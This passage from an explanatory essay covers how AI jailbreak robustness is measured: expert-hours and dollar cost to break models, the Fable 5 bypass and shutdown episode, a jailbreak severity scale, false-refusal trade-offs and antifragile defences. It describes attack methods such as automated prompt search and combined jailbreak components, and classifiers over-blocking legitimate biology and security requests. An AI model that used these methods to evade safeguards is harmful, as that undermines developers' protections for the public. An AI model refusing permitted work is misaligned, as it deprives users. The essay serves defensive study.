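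Claude 4.5 looks fairly reliable in the middle column, yet it abandoned a correct answer at some point in more than half its conversations. In 173 of its 347 failed conversations, it gave wrong answers for at least two turns and then returned to the right one. A survival curve would count all 347 as failures, while the correct answers after each recovery raise average accuracy.

The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show that reasoning made the difference, since the newer models differ from it in many other ways. Talokar and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on harmful help more directly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next completed 14.5% less of the harmful work in English than the ordinary version. GPT-5.1 was also safer with reasoning, though less safe at high effort than at medium.

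### Choosing a number

| Who is asking | Question | Number to use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | How many bad replies should we expect this week? | Average rate per reply in ordinary use, times the number of replies |
| Operator | When should a person take over a long chat? | Hazard at each turn |
| Operator | How many retries should one customer get? | Success rate by number of attempts |
| Regulator | Can a persistent attacker get dangerous help? | Share of dangerous requests broken within a large, stated budget |
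| Regulator | Which of two models holds out longer? | Survival curves from the same attacks and the same judge |
| User | Will my chat go wrong before I finish? | One minus survival at that length, measured in ordinary conversations |
| User | If it goes wrong, will it recover? | Share of bad replies after the first failure, or trough duration |

The number of attempts is only a rough guide to an attacker's effort, so a regulator would also want to know how many hours of expert work a jailbreak takes. It is much less informative to know whether anyone has ever broken a system. NIST describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models.

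Regulators can't always get the figures they need. In a mid-2026 comparison of what developers publish about prompt injection, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts, but OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of repeated attempts, but for getting unsafe help from the model.

Failure rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, although that result does not rule out some remaining risk. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

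## Measuring effort, severity and the cost of blocking

Suppose the shop's assistant fails in 1% of attacks. That could mean anyone can get a small discount by asking a hundred times, or that a professional fraudster who works at it for a week sometimes gets every customer's address. The rate may also be this low only because the assistant refuses to discuss prices with anyone. To tell these cases apart, the owner needs to know how much effort a successful attack takes, how much harm it does, and how many legitimate requests the assistant refuses in order to block other attacks.

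### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the effort needed to jailbreak two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. The institute's testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The first system only required them to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new technique.

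The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the accompanying press release, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a generous summary of two tests, since a lucky guess could have shortened either one. Both attacks worked about equally well once the testers had found them, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The second system's defences only delayed the attackers, but a delay can still be valuable. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and an attack that takes seven hours gives the operator more time to detect it through monitoring.

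Biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, so the figure doesn't apply to other kinds of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025), who leads its red team, said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes in other harmful categories. Davies also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

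More capable models aren't reliably harder to break either. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team's later jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 often took only hours too. Both results concern hacking instead of biology, and the institute had inside information about GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the times aren't comparable with the earlier seven hours and don't simply extend the 40-fold trend.

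Experts may also be able to do more attacking in an hour than they used to. While The New York Times was visiting, the testers used an algorithm that sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Counting only expert hours leaves out this machine time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

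### The cost of a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts assembled another 500. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and hacking.

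| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

If 63 random attacks in 1,000 are universal, an attacker can expect to test about 16 to find one, and the estimated cost is roughly the price of those tests. The full calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate each other. Where the search found no universal attack, the researchers could only estimate a minimum cost.

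Expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal on the two weaker models, from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. An expert would therefore need far fewer tests than the dollar figures are based on, though expert time also costs money.

The researchers deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's replies to improve the next attempt. This helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks in the same month that OpenAI reported the UK institute's repeated successes. The institute revised its attacks as it went and knew more about the defences. OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks it reported before launch. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for one search method, and a different method could be cheaper. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the figures assume an attacker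 who has FAR.AI's toolkit and aren't market prices.

Improvement can be uneven even within one company's models. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but comparable or greater numbers in the other four areas. Attackers can also choose between companies. If several models can help with the same attack, the public's protection depends largely on the model that is easiest to break.

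### The Fable 5 episode

A jailbreak can be easy to find but of little use to an attacker. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether one jailbreak was serious enough to justify shutting down a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", after tests that included an external bug bounty.

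Within days, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about this on Thursday evening. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

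On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

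Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what Amazon had shown. Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

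Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, from those that unlock a specific dangerous behaviour or a whole class of them. In its view, Amazon's technique gave access only to routine defensive work, since people who protect software also need to find its flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw Amazon's report and agreed, telling Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders would normally ask.

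The government had a reason to disagree. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Fable 5 ran Mythos behind safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed within two days. A weaker model's ability to produce the same output doesn't show how much further the technique could have gone. A source familiar with the government's thinking also said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

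The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the technique produced. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models it had compared, and Amazon and the government both had the report. According to Anthropic, US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. But officials had much less evidence on 12 June, so asking for a short pause was defensible. The form of the order is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works just as well for a US citizen as for a foreign national.

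### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, which was part of the problem. Anthropic has been drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each technique on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
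| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

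The capability gain axis concerns expertise in hacking, while the ease of weaponisation axis concerns expertise in using language models. A technique could greatly help skilled hackers and still be useless to anyone who isn't also good at prompting.

The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

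If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. The shop could apply the same rule when a customer tricks the assistant into revealing a discount code that is already on the shop's homepage, since the customer gains nothing from it.

For other jailbreaks, the calculated level is a minimum. Raters may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A narrow technique could also deserve a higher level if it revealed one very serious flaw in widely used software. This rule stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing score, but people can still argue about the individual axes and who should do the grading.

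Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how existing tools affect a jailbreak's rating. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, the capability gain would have been large, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it then. If someone gets the same output from a model today, the gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

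That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But existing tools include other AI models, so one company's weak safeguards can make another company's jailbreaks look less severe. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for hacking in Grok 4.5 for $24, so attackers arguably already have access to whatever a jailbroken Grok can do.

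A score on this scale also depends on how thoroughly someone has explored the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably have been rated CJS-0. But officials were worried about what else might get through, and a score for the outputs in one report doesn't measure that. Before rating the capability gain as zero, testers should at least try the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do.

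### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence against this kind of surprise is the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. To decide where the band should lie, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are potentially very harmful but also part of security professionals' normal work.
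- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large share of the third and, by mistake, some of the fourth, so security professionals lose legitimate help. Anthropic made this margin of extra blocking much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

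The classifier that Anthropic added in June increased false refusals for programmers, but the company didn't say by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how much ordinary work the classifier blocked in order to stop one technique that Anthropic considered minor.

A false refusal on Fable 5 does less harm than it would on many systems, because the system passes blocked requests to a less capable model, at that time Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A programmer with a simple bug may hardly notice the difference, but someone who needs Fable 5's full ability loses most of the benefit of using it.

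Biology users were affected much more. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so a student asking about cells got a weaker model. Anthropic's tests had suggested that Fable 5 could substantially help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and the company judged that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone, including programmers and writers, by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

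Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten the rules for what to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Most of the improvement should be in everyday health questions and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

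A developer can achieve such a reduction by making a classifier less strict, which lets through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones, or by making it better at telling them apart. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling them apart and still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. However, the announcement gives no detection rate before or after the change, so an outsider can't work out how much of the 85% reduction came from each.

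### Comparing systems at equal false-refusal rates

Suppose two companies offer the shop a filter to stop customers from manipulating its assistant. Filter A blocks 95% of attacks and Filter B blocks 90%, but A also blocks 10% of legitimate requests, compared with 2% for B.

Each filter gives every message a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, so the shop can make either filter stricter or more lenient. The shop tests both filters at both false-refusal rates on the same 1,000 attacks and 10,000 legitimate requests.

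| Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks that get past A | Attacks that get past B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 50 | 20 |

Filter B lets through fewer attacks than filter A in both rows. A's headline figure was better only because its threshold was stricter, and the shop could get an even better figure by making B equally strict. If each filter had done better in one row, the shop would need to choose the one that lets through fewer attacks at the false-refusal rate it is willing to accept.

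Published figures often don't show how much harmless activity a safeguard blocks along with the harmful activity. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, but OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate alongside those figures. OpenAI also reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but the refusal rate would also rise if the model had simply become more reluctant to discuss security.

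FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar problem, because it ranks models by the cost of breaking them. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July, more than three weeks before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, so some of the model's resistance in biology may have come from blocking nearly the whole subject. That probably isn't the full explanation, since the test also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked Fable 5's new classifiers. Running the same attacks on the August version, and counting false refusals on both versions, would show how much the broad block contributed.

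The false-refusal rate also depends on which legitimate requests are counted. If biologists send 1% of a chatbot's messages and the system blocks all of them, the overall rate is only about 1%, even though the product is useless to biologists. The operator should measure the rate separately for the groups whose legitimate requests the filter is most likely to block. For the shop, these groups include customers with ordinary questions about sales and refunds.

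### The November 2026 release pause

A developer may still be unwilling to release a model after blocking more requests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

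In June, Anthropic's biology classifier was imprecise, so the company blocked almost the whole subject and released the model anyway. By November, it was withholding models from release. One possible reason is that a wider safety margin helps only if the classifier still flags the request, and a jailbreak can disguise a request well enough to get past even a strict classifier. A wider margin also does more harm to legitimate users as models improve, because each false refusal deprives them of a more capable assistant.

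A pause prevents the public from misusing the unreleased model, but it also denies that model to every legitimate user. Amodei described such delays as costly. Users still have the older models, so they lose the difference between those and the new one, much as a blocked Fable 5 user loses the difference between Fable 5 and Opus.

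## What it would mean for a system to gain from attacks

Anthropic responded to the Amazon bypass with a new classifier, which left Fable 5 better defended in one respect. Some researchers hope to make AI systems antifragile in general, meaning that stress improves them. The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb introduced the term in a 2012 book, and people easily confuse it with weaker properties.

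### Robust, resilient, adaptive and antifragile

Suppose the shop has a filter that blocks 90% of a fixed set of test attacks. Customers attack it for a month, while an identical copy runs in another shop where nobody attacks it. At the end of the month the copy still blocks 90%. The table shows four ways the attacked filter could end up.

| Filter | Before | Worst week | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
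| Robust | 90% | 90% | 90% | The attacks left it unchanged |
| Resilient | 90% | 60% | 90% | A flood of messages overloaded it, and it recovered |
| Adaptive | 90% | 75% | 88% | It altered its rules but ended no better than the copy |
| Antifragile | 90% | 75% | 95% | It altered its rules and ended better than the copy because of the attacks |

An antifragile filter also has to change, so "adaptive" here means changing without gaining. The comparison with an unattacked copy is needed because systems also improve for other reasons. If a routine update had raised both filters to 95%, the attacked filter would have gained nothing from the attacks.

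Engineers in other fields make similar distinctions. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024), a study of city traffic by Sun, Makridis and colleagues, defines robustness as resisting minor disturbances and resilience as recovering from major ones. The researchers warn that a system can adapt without performing better as disruptions grow. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) notes that Taleb uses "resilience" only for a return to the earlier state, without improvement. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a single scale on which a system scores positive when disturbances improve its performance, zero when they make no difference and negative when they reduce it.

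Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, a group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, knew of no antifragile AI model when they wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). They considered it debatable whether the randomness in ordinary training counts as antifragile design. Their paper focused on systems that finish learning before anyone uses them, which have little opportunity to gain from stress in use.

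### The curvature of the response to stress

The mathematical definition comes from *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012). The paper describes a fragile thing as harmed by variability in its surroundings and an antifragile thing as helped by it, and links both properties to the curvature of the response to stress. A coffee cup suffers more from one hard knock than from a hundred knocks that are each a hundredth as hard, because the harm rises faster and faster as the knocks get harder.

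Their numerical example is a government that expects 9% unemployment and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. If those two outcomes are equally likely, average unemployment is still 9%, but the average deficit is

(75 + 550) / 2 = 312.5 billion

Uncertainty about unemployment has therefore added 112.5 billion to the expected deficit. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any function *f* that curves upwards:

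E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

Here E means the average, *X* is unemployment and *f* gives the deficit. Because a deficit is a harm, the upward curve makes the government's budget fragile. If *f* measured a benefit, the same curve would make variability helpful.

Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, apply the idea to medicine by comparing two equal doses of a drug with a larger dose followed by a smaller one, such as 120% and then 80%. The effect of the unevenness is

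F = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

where *x* is the even dose and *λ* is the size of the variation. The sign that counts as favourable depends on whether *f* measures a benefit or a harm.

The same formula works for attacks on the shop. Suppose its assistant gives away 4 discounts an hour when it faces 80 attacks an hour, 10 when it faces 100 and 12 when it faces 120. The number levels off because an alarm triggers extra checks when attacks are unusually frequent. If attacks alternate between 80 and 120 an hour, the shop loses an average of 8 discounts an hour, compared with 10 under a steady 100, so its response has favourable curvature.

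But without attacks, the shop would lose no discounts. Favourable curvature means that uneven stress does less harm than steady stress with the same average, not that an attacked system does better than one left alone.

Improvement over time would mean that the whole curve moves. For example, 100 attacks an hour might win 10 discounts from the shop this month but only 6 next month. If the model is frozen and the rest of the system stays the same, each new conversation starts from the same place, so the system can show favourable curvature but can't improve over time.

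Taleb and West emphasise that favourable curvature applies only to one kind of stress over a limited range. Taleb and Douady also require protection against severe losses, so they need at least two numbers to measure antifragility. A filter that benefits from many small attempts to get discounts would fail their definition if a more determined attack could make it reveal every customer's address.

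Researchers sometimes use "antifragile" in a relative sense. Sun and colleagues trained a traffic controller that performed up to 41.9% better than the alternatives under growing disruptions, and they describe it as antifragile relative to those alternatives. A controller can fit that description by deteriorating less than the others, even if traffic still flows worse than it would without disruptions.

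### A definition based on regret

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, offers a definition for systems that make one decision after another. It uses regret, a standard measure in learning theory of how much worse a system did than the best choices available. Suppose attackers change tactics every week and the shop adjusts its filter in response. If the shop's setting lets through 10 attacks in a week when the best setting would have let through 2, its regret for that week is 8. Over *T* weeks, the total is

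R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ)

where ℓₜ is the loss in week *t*, aₜ is the shop's setting and uₜ is the best setting for that week. Jin compares this total with *V*, a measure of how much conditions change, such as the total distance the best setting moves from week to week. The system is antifragile if

R = h(V)

for some function *h* that never exceeds *V* and is strictly concave, which means that it curves downwards. For example, if regret grows as the square root of *V*, four times as much change only doubles it.

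Regret still grows in that example. A filter could meet Jin's definition and still do worse whenever attackers change tactics more often, as long as its regret grew less than proportionally. This property is useful but weaker than gaining from attacks.

The definition is also hard to satisfy, though Jin makes it easier by holding conditions constant for *K* steps at a time. When *K* is 1, the best setting can change at every step, and success would require something like perfect prediction. Earlier mathematical results show that no method can make regret grow more slowly than the number of steps if changes are frequent and unpredictable enough.

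Jin replies that these proofs assume the worst case, while real environments often have patterns that a system can learn. That seems reasonable for electricity demand but is less reassuring about attackers, who have good reason to be unpredictable. Jin suggests, though, that attackers may also have weaknesses a defender can exploit.

### The argument for antifragile AI safety

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that the whole field of AI safety should aim at antifragility. Their argument has roughly four premises:

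1. Attacks and conditions keep changing after a system's release, so the results of a single safety test go out of date.
2. Developers have an incomplete picture of the world, so severe failures that they consider almost impossible will eventually happen.
3. Systems that face no new challenges lose their ability to handle surprises.
4. Controlled stress, followed by updates, can remove weaknesses faster than new ones accumulate.

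They conclude that developers should keep testing and updating systems throughout deployment and judge safety by whether it improves.

The first premise is well supported, for example by Nasr and colleagues' success against published defences.

Jin and Lee support the second premise with mathematics. They define a "robustness gap" as the difference in real-world performance between the best possible strategy and the strategy that looks best to the developer. There is no gap in a world with only two states or a single step, but for any larger world they can construct a mistaken picture that makes a disastrous strategy look best. This shows that such mistakes are possible. Jin and Lee also claim that severe failures are inevitable, but they support that claim with historical examples, such as new kinds of attack that researchers had dismissed as impractical.

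The third premise fits frozen models poorly, because their weights don't decay from lack of practice. They may fall behind as attackers improve, but the first premise already covers that. Developers could make later versions worse by training them too narrowly. That is a reason to vary the training, but not necessarily to expose the system to attackers.

Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Jin and Lee acknowledge that reliably shrinking the gap remains an open problem, especially when severe failures are rare and attackers adapt faster than developers.

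Their test for antifragility is whether the average gap falls over time:

(1/T) Σ Δₜ

where Δₜ is the gap after update *t*. An average can keep falling after a system has started to get worse. If the gap is 10, then 2, then 3, the average goes from 10 to 6 to 5, even though the latest update increased the gap. The test also doesn't ask what caused the improvement. A developer who never looked at an attack but found a better training method could pass it.

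Jin and Lee argue that ordinary updates are not enough because weaknesses can appear faster than developers patch them. Some may prefer a fixed level of risk because it makes certification simpler, but Jin and Lee argue that rare disasters become almost certain over a long enough period. They accept that publishing weaknesses can help attackers, and recommend telling the affected developers first.

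The most obvious objection is that deliberately stressing a safety-critical system is dangerous. Jin and Lee recommend simulations, isolated test environments and gradual releases. If a test can only be run in live use, they want users to consent and the system to have a fallback.

These precautions cover planned tests, but much of what a deployed system could learn from happens in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for consent. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, the transcript may help the developer protect later users, but it doesn't help that user. The average gap can fall even though that user was harmed. Jin and Lee don't weigh this harm against the later gain. They also give little attention to the possibility that users will deliberately teach a system the wrong lesson.

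### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) of Santander bank's AI laboratory looked for early signs that a system could learn from stress. They tested five arrangements of language models on banking-risk questions, including a single agent, a team of specialists, a debate and an ensemble of independent analysts.

The researchers wrote 50 ordinary prompts and made ten harder versions of each. They varied four stressors: contradictory evidence, too much information, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures. The experiment had no attackers, so it tested responses to difficult inputs rather than to manipulation.

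An automated judge scored each answer on four qualities, including coherence and how well it resolved contradictions. Average quality fell by 31.8–35.4% on the harder prompts, so none of the five arrangements was antifragile in the ordinary sense of the word.

The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's scores from the strength of each stressor, and ran it backwards to estimate how much stress would best explain each set of scores. They called an arrangement "antifragility-compatible" if these estimates were more spread out than the stress they had actually applied. For the ensemble, the spread was 0.1861 for the applied stress and 0.2836 for the estimates, a gap of 0.0975. All five gaps were at least 0.078, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

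The label means that the responses to stress may contain a pattern from which some future mechanism could learn. De la Chica and colleagues make clear that it does not mean the system has improved or will improve, and they did not build or test a learning mechanism. The ensemble had the largest gap and also the largest fall in quality.

Even the weaker claim is uncertain, because random errors in the judge's scores could produce a positive gap. Running the formula backwards turns an unusually high or low score into an unusual estimate of stress, which widens the spread of the estimates. The confidence intervals come from resampling the same scores, so they don't rule out that errors produced the gap. The formula explained slightly less than half of the variation in scores, so these errors could be large.

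### Who or what gains

A model can gain from attacks within a single conversation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the medical test, probably because the growing context made the manipulation easier to recognise. The gain disappears when the customer opens a new chat, unless a memory or monitoring system retains the warning.

A deployed system can gain after an update even if the model inside it stays the same, as when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5. Jin and Lee point out that such filters don't necessarily make the underlying model antifragile. This matters less to the shop, because its customers interact with the model and the filter together.

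Developers can also learn from an attack without improving the attacked system. They might use the lesson only in their next model, or withdraw the old one. Taleb and Douady's example of natural selection is similar. A volatile environment favours robust species and eliminates others, so the process gains while some of the participants are lost. The UK business with the over-generous chatbot may have taught its software supplier something useful, but the business still had to deal with the dispute.

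Anyone who claims that a system is antifragile should therefore specify what improved. A developer's growing expertise is valuable, but it doesn't protect a shop that still runs last year's system.

### A controlled test for gain

To find out whether attacks have improved a deployed system, a developer needs to estimate how good it would have become without them. One way is to run an experiment with two copies:

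1. Before the attacks begin, make two identical copies of the system.
2. Update one copy with data from the attacks and the other without it. Give both the same staff time, computing power and amount of training data.
3. Adjust both copies until they wrongly block the same share of legitimate requests.
4. Ask testers who don't know which copy is which to try held-out attacks, meaning kinds of attack that neither update used.
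5. Compare the cost to break, such as the hours of expert work needed for a first success.

Suppose both copies take 10 hours to break at the start. After the updates, the copy with attack data takes 40 hours and the copy without it takes 30.

| Copy | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated with attack data | 10 hours | 40 hours | 30 hours |
| Updated without attack data | 10 hours | 30 hours | 20 hours |

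The attack data accounts for 10 hours of the 30-hour rise, because the system would have gained the other 20 anyway. Without the second copy for comparison, the developer might attribute all 30 to the attacks.

Testers use new attacks because the updated copy might do well on the original ones only by having memorised them. They also match false refusals so that a stricter threshold doesn't look like a gain. Judging whether real defences pass a test like this requires evidence about training on attacks.

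One pair of numbers would not be enough, since a tester can get lucky. The developer should use several teams and handle unfinished attempts with survival analysis. Jin also argues that observing a system through a single history is not enough, and recommends exposing it to different levels of stress. The developer could do this by giving other copies of the system a quarter or half of the attack data. If the effort needed to break a copy rose steadily with the amount of data it received, that would strengthen the case that the attacks caused the gain.

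Another copy could learn from paid red-teaming instead of attacks in live use. If that copy also took 40 hours to break, the developer could have had the same benefit without exposing customers to the original failures. The argument for learning from real attacks is strongest when they reveal something that red-teaming misses.

Published comparisons rarely have these controls. The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold figure, for example, can't show how much of the difference came from studying attacks.

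### What reliability-growth models add

Software engineers have long used reliability-growth models to study how programs improve as people find and fix faults. In one of the simplest, the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, a program starts with *N* faults, and each causes failures at the same rate *φ*. After engineers have fixed *k* of them, the expected time to the next failure is

1 / [φ(N − k)]

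Suppose a program has five faults, each of which causes a failure once every 100 hours on average. The first failure should come after about 20 hours. As engineers fix the faults one by one, the expected wait for the next failure grows to 25, 33, 50 and finally 100 hours.

Such a model uses the whole series of failures, while the experiment with two copies compares only the start and the end. The model can show whether progress is slowing and estimate how many faults remain. For the shop's assistant, it would use the hours of attack before each new jailbreak. But it can't replace the control copy, because it doesn't show whether the developer would have fixed the same faults anyway.

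The estimates also depend on assumptions that attackers tend to violate.

| Assumption | What happens under attack |
|---|---|
| The number of faults is fixed at the start | New features and attack techniques create new weaknesses |
| Each repair removes a fault and adds none | Attackers can vary a technique until it gets past the repair |
| Failures occur independently | One success shows attackers where to look next |
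| Testing resembles later use | Attackers search for unusual inputs that testers missed |
| Engineers observe every failure | Successful attackers may keep quiet |

Counting calendar days between jailbreaks is also a problem, because the shop's assistant will appear to improve when attackers get bored, as Anthropic's staff did with Claudius. Counting hours of attack is better, although an hour from an expert with automated tools tests the assistant far more than an hour from a casual bargain hunter. Later models relax some of the assumptions, for example by allowing repairs to introduce new faults. They still extrapolate from past failures, so a new attack technique can suddenly make their forecasts wrong.

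## Whether defences improve when trained on attacks

After a customer talks a shop's AI assistant into giving a discount, the software supplier can use the conversation to train a better filter. Most claims that AI systems learn from attacks depend on some version of this process.

### The repair loop

1. Collect attacks. The operator gathers conversations in which the system failed, from red-teaming, monitoring or users' reports.
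2. Label them. A judge marks which messages were attacks and which replies broke the rules.
3. Generate variants. A language model rewrites each attack in other words and languages, and for other forbidden requests.
4. Retrain. The developer trains the model or its safety classifier on the attacks, mixed with legitimate requests so that it learns to tell them apart.
5. Check false refusals. If the new version blocks too many legitimate requests, the developer adjusts the threshold or adds more harmless examples.
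6. Release the new version.
7. Attack it again, preferably with new people and new methods.

Training a defence on past attacks works best if they share a pattern with attacks that nobody has tried yet. A filter trained on messages from twenty customers who falsely claimed to have a wholesale account may learn to flag unverified claims in general, and so also stop a customer who poses as the owner's nephew. But it may learn only to flag the word "wholesale", in which case it would do very well on the old attacks but miss the supposed nephew and block genuine wholesale customers.

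The improvement from training on attacks can also be lost at other steps. The operator can't collect attacks it never noticed, and a judge's mistakes become part of the training data. Retraining can make the model forget what it learned from earlier attacks. Attackers also respond to the new version, and adaptive attacks have broken defences trained on earlier attacks.

### Early experiments with repeated attacks

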